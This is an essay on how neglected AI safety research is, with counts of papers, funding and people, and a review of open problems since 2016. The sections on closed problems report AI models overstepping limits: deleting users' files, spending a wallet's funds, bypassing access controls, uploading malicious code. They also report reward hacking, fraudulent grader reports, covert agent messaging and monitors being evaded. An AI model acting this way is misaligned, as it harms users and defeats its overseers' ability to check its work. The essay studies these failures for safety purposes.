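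That doesn't make half of all safety papers worthless, because some benchmarks appear in many more papers than others, and a benchmark that misleads when used to compare models can still be useful for testing a technique on one model. For example, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. But they accept that it may be a fair way to compare methods of improving one model's confidence estimates. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

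The finding suggests where extra safety work adds least. If a problem shrinks as models improve, companies will probably reduce it anyway, and another safety researcher may add little even if hardly anyone works on it. If it gets worse, as flattery did in this sample, extra work could add much more, but a count of papers gives both kinds of work equal weight.

Later work complicates this picture but doesn't overturn it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a more capable model can be more dangerous, since it may be able to help design a weapon when an older model couldn't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, found that safety and capability were only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general capability gains would predict, which means that targeted safety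 work can achieve something scaling doesn't.

Benchmarks for agents can also give inconsistent results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a comparison of four agent-safety benchmarks on 12 models that found little agreement among the benchmarks. Two papers could therefore both report safer agents while measuring different things, so the number of such papers is a poor guide to overall progress.

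### Work that conferences miss

Conference counts miss some of the field's most useful research. Silva and Oduro's count of papers at ten conferences omits *Safetywashing*, which Ren and colleagues published in a NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. Silva and Oduro excluded that track, along with workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports.

Conference counts may miss more safety research than they include. A search of preprints for safety-specific phrases finds 3,813 distinct papers from 2025, three times the ten-conference total and five times the three-conference total for that year. Some of these preprints are weak or irrelevant, but others are important papers whose authors saw no need to submit them to a conference. Safety companies and nonprofits also publish much of their research on their own websites.

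AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. It accounts for only 9 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count. Yet Redwood Research, the lab that developed much of this approach, is expected to receive one of Coefficient Giving's larger grants. A donor who looked only at conferences could easily think almost nobody worked on control.

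Work missing from the conference counts would distort the trend less if it were a constant share of the total, but that share may be falling. Safety preprints grew 11-fold between 2021 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences grew 24-fold. Different definitions may explain the gap. But researchers may also be sending a larger share of their safety work to conferences as reviewers become more interested in it, in which case the conference counts would exaggerate the growth of the research.

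Conference counts are also a poor early warning. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to use patterns in earlier publications to predict which AI topics would surge. They set their criteria on data up to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. The criteria identified 63% of the topics that surged, but only 27% of the flagged topics surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. This is better than guessing, but not reliable enough for a funder to predict which research area will be crowded in two years.

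### Authors from outside the field

By McAleese's count, the number of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025. Over the same years, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. To produce that increase alone, safety staff would each have had to publish nearly eight times as many papers as before, so most of the growth must have come from other people.

The three-conference team checked this by searching the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to one of them. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers with available full text did. The number of safety papers without a known tie rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth in safety papers.

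The search must have missed some ties, because the list is incomplete and some acknowledgements are hard to find. But half of the 2026 papers could have a tie only if the search missed more than two-thirds of the ties. Open Philanthropy, the most often acknowledged philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of only 120 papers across all years, about 5% of the total, and the next appears in 10.

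One interpretation is that safety has become a mainstream research topic that universities and technology companies now work on without specialist grants, as a funder trying to build a field would hope. ETO's broader data are consistent with this. Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Annual output grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States, which makes the omission of most Chinese groups from McAleese's headcount more serious.

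The other interpretation is that researchers now present ordinary work on language models as safety research, which dilutes the topic. A new method for getting a chatbot to swear may count as safety research, but it won't necessarily help anyone control a system that is trying to deceive them.

These interpretations give very different estimates of how neglected the field is. Suppose every paper takes the same amount of work, and papers with a tie represent McAleese's 600 technical staff. If all other papers are equally relevant, the technical workforce is equivalent to about 3,800 people. If only one in ten is relevant, it is equivalent to about 920. Compared with a workforce of 600, the first figure lowers the field's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about 1.6 points, and the second lowers it by about 0.4. The 3,800 figure is probably too high because dedicated staff publish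 so much of their work outside conferences.

The evidence for dilution is mixed. Silva and Oduro found that safety became more central to the papers in their safety class as the field grew, whereas one would expect it to become less central if authors were just adding a fashionable label. But they also found very few papers mainly about catastrophic risks, and a paper entirely about safety can still be of little use against the dangers that the field's funders care about most.

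Papers with a known tie to the safety field rose from 0.2% of everything the three conferences accepted in 2019 to about 1.3% in 2026, so the literature would have grown even if every other paper were irrelevant. A better test of those other papers would be to give experienced safety researchers a random sample, with the authors' names removed, and ask which papers had changed what they would do next. If most of the useful papers came from outside the field, a funder would have less reason to pay for more work on the same topics and more reason to look for problems that mainstream researchers were still avoiding.

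## Breakdowns by sub-problem

The three-conference count can also show which safety problems researchers publish on and which they avoid. It covers 2,328 safety papers, each assigned to one of 17 topics. Six topics account for 89% of the papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), safeguards such as filters on a model's answers (199), and scalable oversight (164). The other 11 topics share 267 papers.

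The age of the topics explains little of this imbalance. Tests for dangerous capabilities and for scheming barely appear in the early years, but 75% of all the safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, when those topics were well established.

### Where people publish

A second count helps distinguish neglected topics from those whose researchers publish elsewhere. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorted a year of preprints, blog posts and papers into about 70 research agendas. For most of these agendas, it also estimated how many people work on them. Arb calls the review shallow because its staff aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent about two hours on each entry.

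| Topic | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Closest agenda in Arb Research's review | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Reverse engineering (one of 14 agendas) | 100–200 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Iterative alignment | over 500 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Capability evaluations | over 100 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Scheming evaluations | 30–60 |
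| AI control | 9 | Control | 5–50 |
| Biological risk | 3 | Biological and chemical weapons evaluations | 10–50 |
| AI welfare | 2 | Not covered | – |

AI control is the clearest case of a topic whose researchers publish outside the three conferences. Arb lists 22 pieces of control work from a single year, more than twice as many as the conferences accepted in eight years. The conferences accepted 73 interpretability papers for every control paper, while the ratio in Arb's review is about nine to one, counting some interpretability work more than once. Arb may have missed more interpretability papers than control papers, because it searched for phrases such as "AI safety" that many interpretability papers don't use. The true ratio is probably between the two.

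The gap in biological risk is partly real, but it may also reflect how the work was counted. The conference team gave each paper only one topic, so a test of whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus may count as a dangerous-capability evaluation rather than as biological-risk research. Companies also report such tests in the documents they release with new models. Still, even Arb's estimate of 10–50 people is small for a danger that the field's funders take so seriously.

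Alignment training, by contrast, is crowded on both measures. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it, which is close to McAleese's count of 600 for the whole technical field. Most of the people in Arb's estimate work at AI companies, which need this training to make their products usable and would pay for it without donors.

A low count can also mean that people tried a topic and left. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals, has 27 conference papers. It was once central to the field, but donors shifted to funding experiments on language models. In 2024 MIRI, the institute that had led the work, moved from technical research to communications and policy. More researchers might still help, but the count may be low because people decided the approach wasn't working.

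### Money and papers out of step

Comparing funding with papers might reveal topics that researchers care about but funders overlook. One member of the online AI safety community built a dataset of 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The dataset sorts these events into 18 research directions, and its creator compared each direction's grants with its number of preprints. Interpretability had about 37 times as many preprints as its grants would predict, while governance, scalable oversight and agent foundations had fewer than predicted.

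The figure of 37 is interpretability's ratio of preprints to grant dollars, divided by the same ratio for the whole field. A high figure could mean that a direction is short of money, that somebody other than grantmakers pays for the work, or that the dataset is missing grants.

The dataset is missing interpretability grants. It has only 79 grants for the whole field, with $1.04 million labelled as interpretability and $83.6 million not assigned to any direction. Another database lists more than 4,500 grants, though some are for other causes.

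A few grants from one funder are enough to show how far off the figure is. Open Philanthropy gave $2.64 million to the research group EleutherAI for Nora Belrose's interpretability work. It gave David Bau's group at Northeastern University $562,000 in 2022 and added $1.1 million (Open Philanthropy, 2024). It also gave $1 million to Harvard for interpretability and related safety research, and $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger.

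These five grants total $6.0 million, nearly six times the dataset's figure of $1.04 million. Using the larger figure reduces the mismatch from 37 to about 6. Spending outside grants could easily account for the rest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own interpretability teams, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Adding Goodfire's money alone would bring interpretability slightly below the field's average number of papers per dollar. The dataset's figure therefore doesn't show how much the field spends on interpretability, and the mismatch is weak evidence that the topic needs more money.

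Other directions have the opposite problem, because their totals include money that also paid for other work. The dataset records no grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. But $66 million of that is the announced budgets of the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and the European AI Office, some of it spread over four or five years. Control has $32 million in grants to Redwood Research from 2021 to 2023, but Redwood did not set out control as a research agenda until 2023, so some of the money must have paid for earlier work.

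The author warns that the event counts for each direction measure how much was recorded, not how much happened. For example, governance accounts for 26 of the 82 non-grant events since 2024, but summits and new laws are easy to find in official records. The author also searched more thoroughly for recent events than for old ones, so the dataset exaggerates the field's growth.

### Problems outside the usual categories

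Some of the strongest claims of neglect concern problems that these breakdowns hardly cover. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, argued in October 2025 that the movement should work on many more of the problems that very capable AI could bring. His list included AI character (the values and habits that developers train into models), AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally), mass persuasion, and small groups using AI to seize power. He thought a person who took up one of these problems would generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher.

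His main evidence was the supply of people. Technical safety has several large training programmes, and some employers offer new researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. He described the equivalent pipeline for many of the other problems as "almost nonexistent".

AI character seems less neglected than the other sub-problems. Arb's review includes two agendas on it, one on shaping a model's personality and one on writing the rules it should follow, with 24 pieces of work in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI fund much of this work. Many people at these companies work on how to give a model a particular character, but that doesn't show that enough people are asking which character it should have. Anthropic also has a team on AI welfare. The count of two conference papers on that subject is a poor measure of how much work exists, because philosophers mostly publish elsewhere.

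80,000 Hours has since added a profile of extreme power concentration to its list of problems. The profile's author found surprisingly little analysis of one part of the problem, the use of AI to stop people from understanding what is happening and organising in response. In reply, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving hoped that ten times as many people would be working on power concentration by 2027, but expected "rough going" for the first 50 because so much of the problem was still undefined.

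Suppose 50 people work on power concentration and 1,500 on AI safety. One more person adds 2% to the first group and 0.07% to the second. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, that person would do 30 times as much good on power concentration. But a field that still has to define its problem may be on the flat early part of an S-shaped curve of returns, where one more person achieves little.

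MacAskill similarly says these areas can absorb far fewer people than AI safety can, and compares them with AI risk in about 2014. He expects most interested people to work on something else for now and switch when there are organisations to join. He also accepts that his case is much weaker for anyone who thinks AI is very likely to take over, since preventing that would then matter more than almost anything else. His claim therefore depends on a view about importance, which counting the people working on each problem can't settle.

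### Research and advocacy

In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI safety has plenty of money for research but very little for political advocacy. The research fellowship MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. That year, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000 on lobbying, while 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the federal government.

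American tax law helps keep the two kinds of money apart. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Nonprofits called 501(c)(4)s can lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't deductible. Many foundations can't easily fund these groups, and others worry about their own reputations, so the writer urged individual donors to fill the gap.

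Because the donor loses the tax deduction, advocacy has to do more good per dollar than charity to be the better gift. In the writer's example, a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity, which costs the donor $658,750 after federal tax. A lobbying group would receive only $658,750 for the same personal cost, so each dollar would need to do about 1.5 times as much good there for the donor to prefer it.

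The comparison with industry exaggerates the gap. The $105 million probably includes lobbying on taxes, competition and the companies' other interests. OpenAI spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, while the 11 companies together spent more than 300 times as much. The safety side also includes other groups, such as Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety legislation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

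One reader challenged the writer's count of only three policy grants among 158 from Coefficient's AI fund in 2025, and quickly named five more, each above $1 million. The writer admitted that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method, but said all five seemed to have gone to ordinary charities. Another reader thought the important division was between research and advocacy, whatever an organisation's tax status, because advocacy charities such as PauseAI were short of money too. He was unsure how lobbying compared with other advocacy, and said the secrecy of lobbying makes it hard to tell who does it well.

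A third reader, with five or six years of experience in lobbying and advocacy, had found only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in Britain in up to a year of searching. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that advocacy groups there are shorter of money for hiring than of candidates.

This shortage would not have shown up in McAleese's headcount, which combines advocacy with governance and policy work, the fastest-growing part of the field. In early 2024, two of the main AI safety lobbying groups had ten registered lobbyists between them, and one has since closed. A student who saw only the combined figure might conclude that political work was becoming crowded, even if most of the growth was in policy research.

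### How finely to divide a field

Dividing a field into small enough pieces will make some of them look neglected. Of Arb's roughly 70 agendas, 18 have an estimated ten people or fewer. If Arb had divided the same people among 700 agendas, nearly all of the agendas would have looked neglected.

The neglectedness formula avoids this mistake if analysts apply it consistently. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, and someone divides it into 100 equal parts with 10 people each. One more person adds 0.1% to the whole field but 10% to a single part, so working on the part looks a hundred times better. But each part contains only a hundredth of the problem, so the person does the same amount of good either way. A part is a better place to work only if it has a larger share of the problem than of the people. Smaller parts are easier to call neglected, but the claim is harder to check because their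 share of the problem is harder to estimate.

The choice of categories can also determine which topics look crowded. Control, monitoring and safeguards all involve limiting the damage an untrustworthy system can do. Merged into one topic, they would have 261 conference papers and rank fifth, while control alone ranks near the bottom. Arb defines an agenda loosely, by similar methods, similar aims or a shared group of people, and it split and merged many agendas while writing the review. An agenda that seems to shrink from one year's review to the next may only have had some of its papers moved to a new category.

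Dividing a field into sub-problems is more meaningful when researchers, methods and money can't easily move between them. Arb estimates that only 1–10 people work on steganography evaluations, which test whether a model can hide messages in ordinary text, and 10–100 work on chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. But the two require similar skills, and Artur Zolkowski was the first author of a paper on each in the same year. If steganography became urgent, dozens of people could probably start working on it within months.

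A small number of researchers on a topic is weaker evidence of a missed opportunity when people can switch to it freely, just as a small budget is weaker evidence when other funders are well informed. A valuable topic can go without researchers for years if people can't switch to it. Retraining an engineer as a virologist or lobbyist, for example, takes much longer than moving that engineer to another kind of model test.

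Researchers with the right skills for an unpopular topic may still stay away because companies pay more for another one or conference reviewers prefer that one. Analysts could look for such cases in the public three-conference data by counting how many authors publish on both topics. If many authors move in one direction and few in the other, pay or prestige may be keeping people out of a topic they could work on.

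It also matters whether success on one sub-problem would make work on another unnecessary. Two interpretability methods may be alternative ways to detect the same deception, so if one works well, it hardly matters that few people tried the other. But even complete success in alignment would not solve power concentration, because a perfectly obedient AI system could still help a small group seize control of a country. The 1,500 people working on AI safety therefore don't make that problem much less neglected.

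## Lists of open problems and how many have been closed

Safety researchers have been publishing lists of the problems they want solved since at least 2016, so we can check how many problems on an old list have been closed. This helps show how much of the work is finished, which the number of people working on a topic doesn't. If researchers had closed most of the problems on the list and found few new ones, the field would be close to saturation whatever its size.

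*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known early list, and it illustrates its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In the table, "closed" would mean that developers have a method that works reliably on today's strongest models, and "dissolved" means that the problem stopped mattering because AI changed.

| Problem | How the robot might fail | Score in December 2026 |
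|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Partly closed |
| Reward hacking | It closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Open |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a lost phone because nobody has time to check every decision | Partly closed |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Dissolved, then open again |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Partly closed |

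### Side effects

A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase but can't list everything else it might break, so Amodei and colleagues wanted a general way to discourage damage. The simplest option they considered was to penalise any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that other people made. A better option is to penalise differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

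*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two standard learning algorithms in small artificial worlds. Both earned the visible reward but failed the tests for side effects and reward hacking, as expected, because neither was designed to handle these problems. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) studied side effects in richer worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a method that partly avoided side effects by treating the designer's stated goal as incomplete, but adds that an agent would need to understand the value of everything around it.

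Language models came much closer to that understanding in a different way, by learning from vast amounts of human writing. They generally know that people don't want vases broken or files deleted. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says this training produces something that "understands human values fairly innately".

Knowing what people value doesn't always stop a model from doing damage. Developers no longer have to list everything an agent shouldn't break, but they still can't rely on it to leave those things alone. In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a model from the same family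 that found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it. The model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

### Reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues gave six causes of reward hacking and ten possible remedies. One cause is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain. One remedy was to leave deliberate loopholes as trip wires, so that designers would know if an agent exploited one. They thought fully solving the problem would be very difficult.

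Ten years later, reward hacking is still common. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions that cheated in its own tests of what models can do. In one case Forlini describes, an OpenAI model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI model grading the work marked some of the responses as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's earlier training probably rewarded cheating that the graders missed, which would have made more cheating likely.

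Companies fix particular loopholes. But Anthropic says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, so developers need new remedies just to keep the problem from getting worse.

### Scalable oversight

In 2016, the main difficulty was that people have limited time to evaluate what agents do. Amodei and colleagues wanted agents to learn from a small number of human evaluations, and suggested testing this on Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind succeeded in 2017 by training agents on people's comparisons of short gameplay clips. Their method led to the human-feedback training that companies now use for chatbots, so this version of the problem is closed.

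The name now usually refers to the harder problem of supervising systems whose work people can't judge even with plenty of time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

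AI systems that supervise other AI can also fail. In October 2026, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Anthropic tested whether a new kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have caught the company's recent security incidents. The monitor would have missed the most worrying one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything in the environment as unreal.

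### Safe exploration and distributional shift

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping an agent that learns by trial and error from making a mistake nobody can undo. It was arguably the most studied of the five problems in 2016. Suggested remedies included letting agents explore in simulations, or only where someone could reverse the worst outcome. For example, a drone can experiment high above the ground, where a person has time to take over.

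The problem seemed irrelevant for chatbots because they learned mostly from existing text, and a bad answer during training hurt nobody. It became relevant again when companies began training and testing agents that could use the internet. After its 2026 incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which is one of the 2016 remedies on a much larger scale. OpenAI also slowed its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to a quote from Heath in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Isolation is a good safeguard, but it only postpones the problem if agents eventually have to learn things that a simulation can't teach them.

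Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. Amodei and colleagues set two conditions for handling it well: the system should often still perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly. Today's models come much closer to meeting the first condition than the systems of 2016, which could fail on noisy speech after training on clean recordings. One reason is that today's models train on far more varied data.

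Anthropic's incidents show how badly models can still fail the second condition. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. After checking for a long time, one research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack once it realised its mistake. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

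Confusion doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### Better aligned, but at higher stakes

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, such as following their developers' written specifications. But he thinks the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes, and that nobody has fully solved long-standing problems such as dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to deliberate attack. The graphs are sketches of his intuitions and contain no data.

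When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. That is a large improvement, but harmful acts would still increase if people put the newer models in such situations more than 2.7 times as often. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because the test was a simulation, and the newer models acted only after stating that it was one.

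Some researchers are more optimistic than Barak. Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, since no single new model will be far enough ahead to take control. The incidents partly support him, because Anthropic found the failures, added tests for them and now has models that do better. But his argument holds only if failures stay small enough to recover from, and Greenblatt expects many current methods to stop working once models are far more capable than people.

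The evidence is also mixed on what Barak considers perhaps the best news, that models don't scheme or collude very much, so they can monitor one another. METR catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 involved both overreach and some deception. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But METR relied mostly on public reports and can't rule out much worse cases. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as their own message board. It also reported that the written reasoning of OpenAI's new model, Astra, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

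### Longer lists on different subjects

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published a new list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, five years after the first. Two of its four authors had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new list covered four broad areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this widened the scope of safety.

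By 2024 the list was far longer. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They wrote that language models had raised problems missing from earlier lists. Their list includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and collusion between agents. It also keeps some of the 2016 problems in new forms, such as scalable oversight, which appears among the difficulties of evaluating language models.

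The lists then became more specialised. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a long review covering the problems of a single topic that the 2016 list didn't include. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed 14 problems, mostly from its work on debate, a method that trains AI systems in a game that honest answers are supposed to win. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated an international list that was only a year old.

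The items on these lists differ so much in size that going from five problems to more than 200 questions does not mean 40 times as much work remains. Anwar and colleagues sized each question for roughly one doctoral thesis. If a thesis takes five years, 200 of them would take 1,000 researcher-years, or less than two years for the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's estimate. But those researchers could answer every question about jailbreaks and still not know how to prevent them.

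The length of a list also depends on who writes it and why. Anwar and colleagues describe theirs as a call to action for researchers, so they had little reason to dwell on finished work. The Alignment Project, an international research fund that UK AISI supports, chose areas that it thinks the field underrates. The fund says in *Our priority research areas* that it covers some topics in more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them. It plans to expand the others, so its next list will probably be longer even if nobody discovers a new problem.

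A longer list of open problems can even be a good sign. UK AISI says that alignment has many more well-defined problems than it had a few years ago, enough to occupy about ten times as many theorists. This estimate is more useful than the length of the list because it suggests that theoretical work is far from saturated and that most new theorists could start without waiting for others to finish. However, UK AISI was recruiting researchers and offering them grants when it made the estimate, so it had an incentive to describe plenty of work. The Alignment Project has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, which shows that it found researchers to fund but not that there is room for ten times as many theorists.

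### Why researchers rarely cross off a problem

People can disagree about how many problems are closed because they have no agreed test of success. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests experiments for several of its five problems, and researchers have since done many of them, such as building toy worlds to test side effects and safe exploration, and training agents to play Atari games with little feedback. Much of the list is finished if doing the experiments counts as success. But the paper also asks how we can "ensure" that a robot does no damage, and all five problems are still open by that standard.

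Some lists include a deadline but no test for whether a problem has been solved. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), for example, describes its second problem as solving AI's safety, security and robustness failings by 2050. Arb Research counts the research agendas that address each of a set of classic problems. It found 13 for the danger that a superintelligent system hacks the software supervising it, and three for the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first. These are counts of attempts, and a high count may mean that earlier attempts didn't work.

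A numerical benchmark would make scoring easier, but Ren and colleagues found that safety scores can rise simply because models become more capable. A model can also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build tests that represent how a model behaves in real use.

A safety problem can also reopen, because a method that worked on last year's model can fail on this year's. For example, reading a model's written reasoning was a useful way to catch misbehaviour, and the decline that OpenAI measured in Astra made it less useful, even though no one had been wrong about earlier models. In mathematics, a correct proof stays correct, though mathematicians can accept a flawed one by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that a published proof of the four-colour theorem went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw.

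Research also uncovers problems that nobody could have listed before. Early interpretability researchers hoped to explain a network one neuron at a time, but they found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many then turned to sparse dictionary learning, which looks for patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Sharkey and colleagues now list the weak theoretical foundations of such methods as an open problem. Someone who counted only open problems would have seen no progress, although researchers had learned a lot about why the first approach failed.

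Debate has a similar history. Experiments showed that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so complicated that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. UK AISI's team designed a new form of debate to fix this problem, and half of the problems on the team's list are theoretical questions raised by this research.

### The discovery curve

We could measure how quickly researchers are finding new problems instead of how many they have solved. Testers could sort each incident by kind of failure, then plot the number of kinds found against the number of incidents examined. The curve would rise steeply at first and flatten as more incidents repeated known failures. If new kinds keep appearing at a steady rate, the list is far from complete. Astronomers use similar reasoning to estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered.

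The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If testers have examined 100 incidents and 20 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 20%. If only two kinds have appeared once, it is about 2%.

OpenAI announced six new safety incidents in mid-September, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and its list had reached 19 a month later. Most of the 19 took place in May or June, so the growth shows how fast OpenAI was finding and publishing old incidents. The growth also doesn't measure how many different kinds of incident there were. OpenAI acknowledged in September that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's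 *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

Anthropic's search suggests a flatter curve. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a batch it had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic concluded that the four were more severe examples of failures it had already seen, mainly recklessness and biased reasoning, rather than a new kind of misalignment.

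That is encouraging, but the search looked only for signs of internet access and covered only Anthropic's own transcripts. UK AISI separately reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during its tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic's pre-release tests also failed to predict the four incidents, and none of those tests combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Testers may therefore know most of the ways current models fail but still be discovering which situations cause those failures.

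Whether an incident counts as new also depends on how finely people sort incidents. OpenAI considered the wiki incident similar to others it had already disclosed, but someone who treats cooperation between agents as a separate kind of failure would call it new. Anwar and colleagues had put collusion between agents on their list two years earlier, so the published lists may be more complete than a run of surprising incidents suggests.

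The set of possible failures also grows as models improve, so the curve might never flatten. Researchers could separate this growth from their own oversights by still testing an old model after newer ones come out. New failures found in the old model are ones that testers missed, while failures found only in newer models probably came with their new abilities. Companies already have suitable data. OpenAI, for example, uses AI judges to search past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to group the problems they find. If it published how many kinds of problem had appeared only once, outsiders could estimate how many kinds were still undiscovered.

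### How much of the list is well posed

AI systems can now prove mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Conjectures suit AI because they are stated exactly and a computer can check the proofs. If safety problems had the same form, AI might soon solve most of the problems on the list.

Few of the open problems that UK AISI drew from its work on debate can be settled by a proof. Of the seven theoretical problems, three require a formal definition of a vague idea, such as honesty. An AI system could propose a hundred definitions, but no proof can show which one captures what people mean by honesty. Another entry covers questions that UK AISI calls "crisp", such as whether a new form of debate still works when one debater is less accurate at estimating probabilities. The agenda also points to exact conjectures from the Alignment Research Center, a theory group.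 The seven empirical problems require experiments, some with human participants, and the results might not hold for the next model. UK AISI says that many of its problems are "not concrete enough to work on yet".

Researchers can sometimes make a vague problem exact enough for a mathematician or an AI system to work on. For example, debate relies on human judges, who may be consistently wrong about some subjects. UK AISI proposes assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, then designing a debate that detects when those errors could reverse the answer and reports that it is uncertain. One reader warned that an idea like systematic error can grow to include the whole alignment problem, which makes it too broad to define before anyone uses it.

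Even a complete proof might not make a system safe. UK AISI hopes to show that, with enough data and training, a system will answer correctly except in a tiny fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in a million, a system that answers a billion questions will get about 1,000 wrong. If the errors are random, most will probably be harmless. But a system that could choose which questions to get wrong could save its errors for when they would do the most damage.

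AI may therefore close the well-posed problems quickly and leave the rest. Suppose 20 problems on a list of 100 are well posed, and AI solves all 20 in a year. The list would be 20% shorter, but the solved problems would be the easiest to state, not necessarily the most important. Extra people would then be most useful for turning the other 80 into precise questions.

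## Direct evidence on what the next grant or researcher adds

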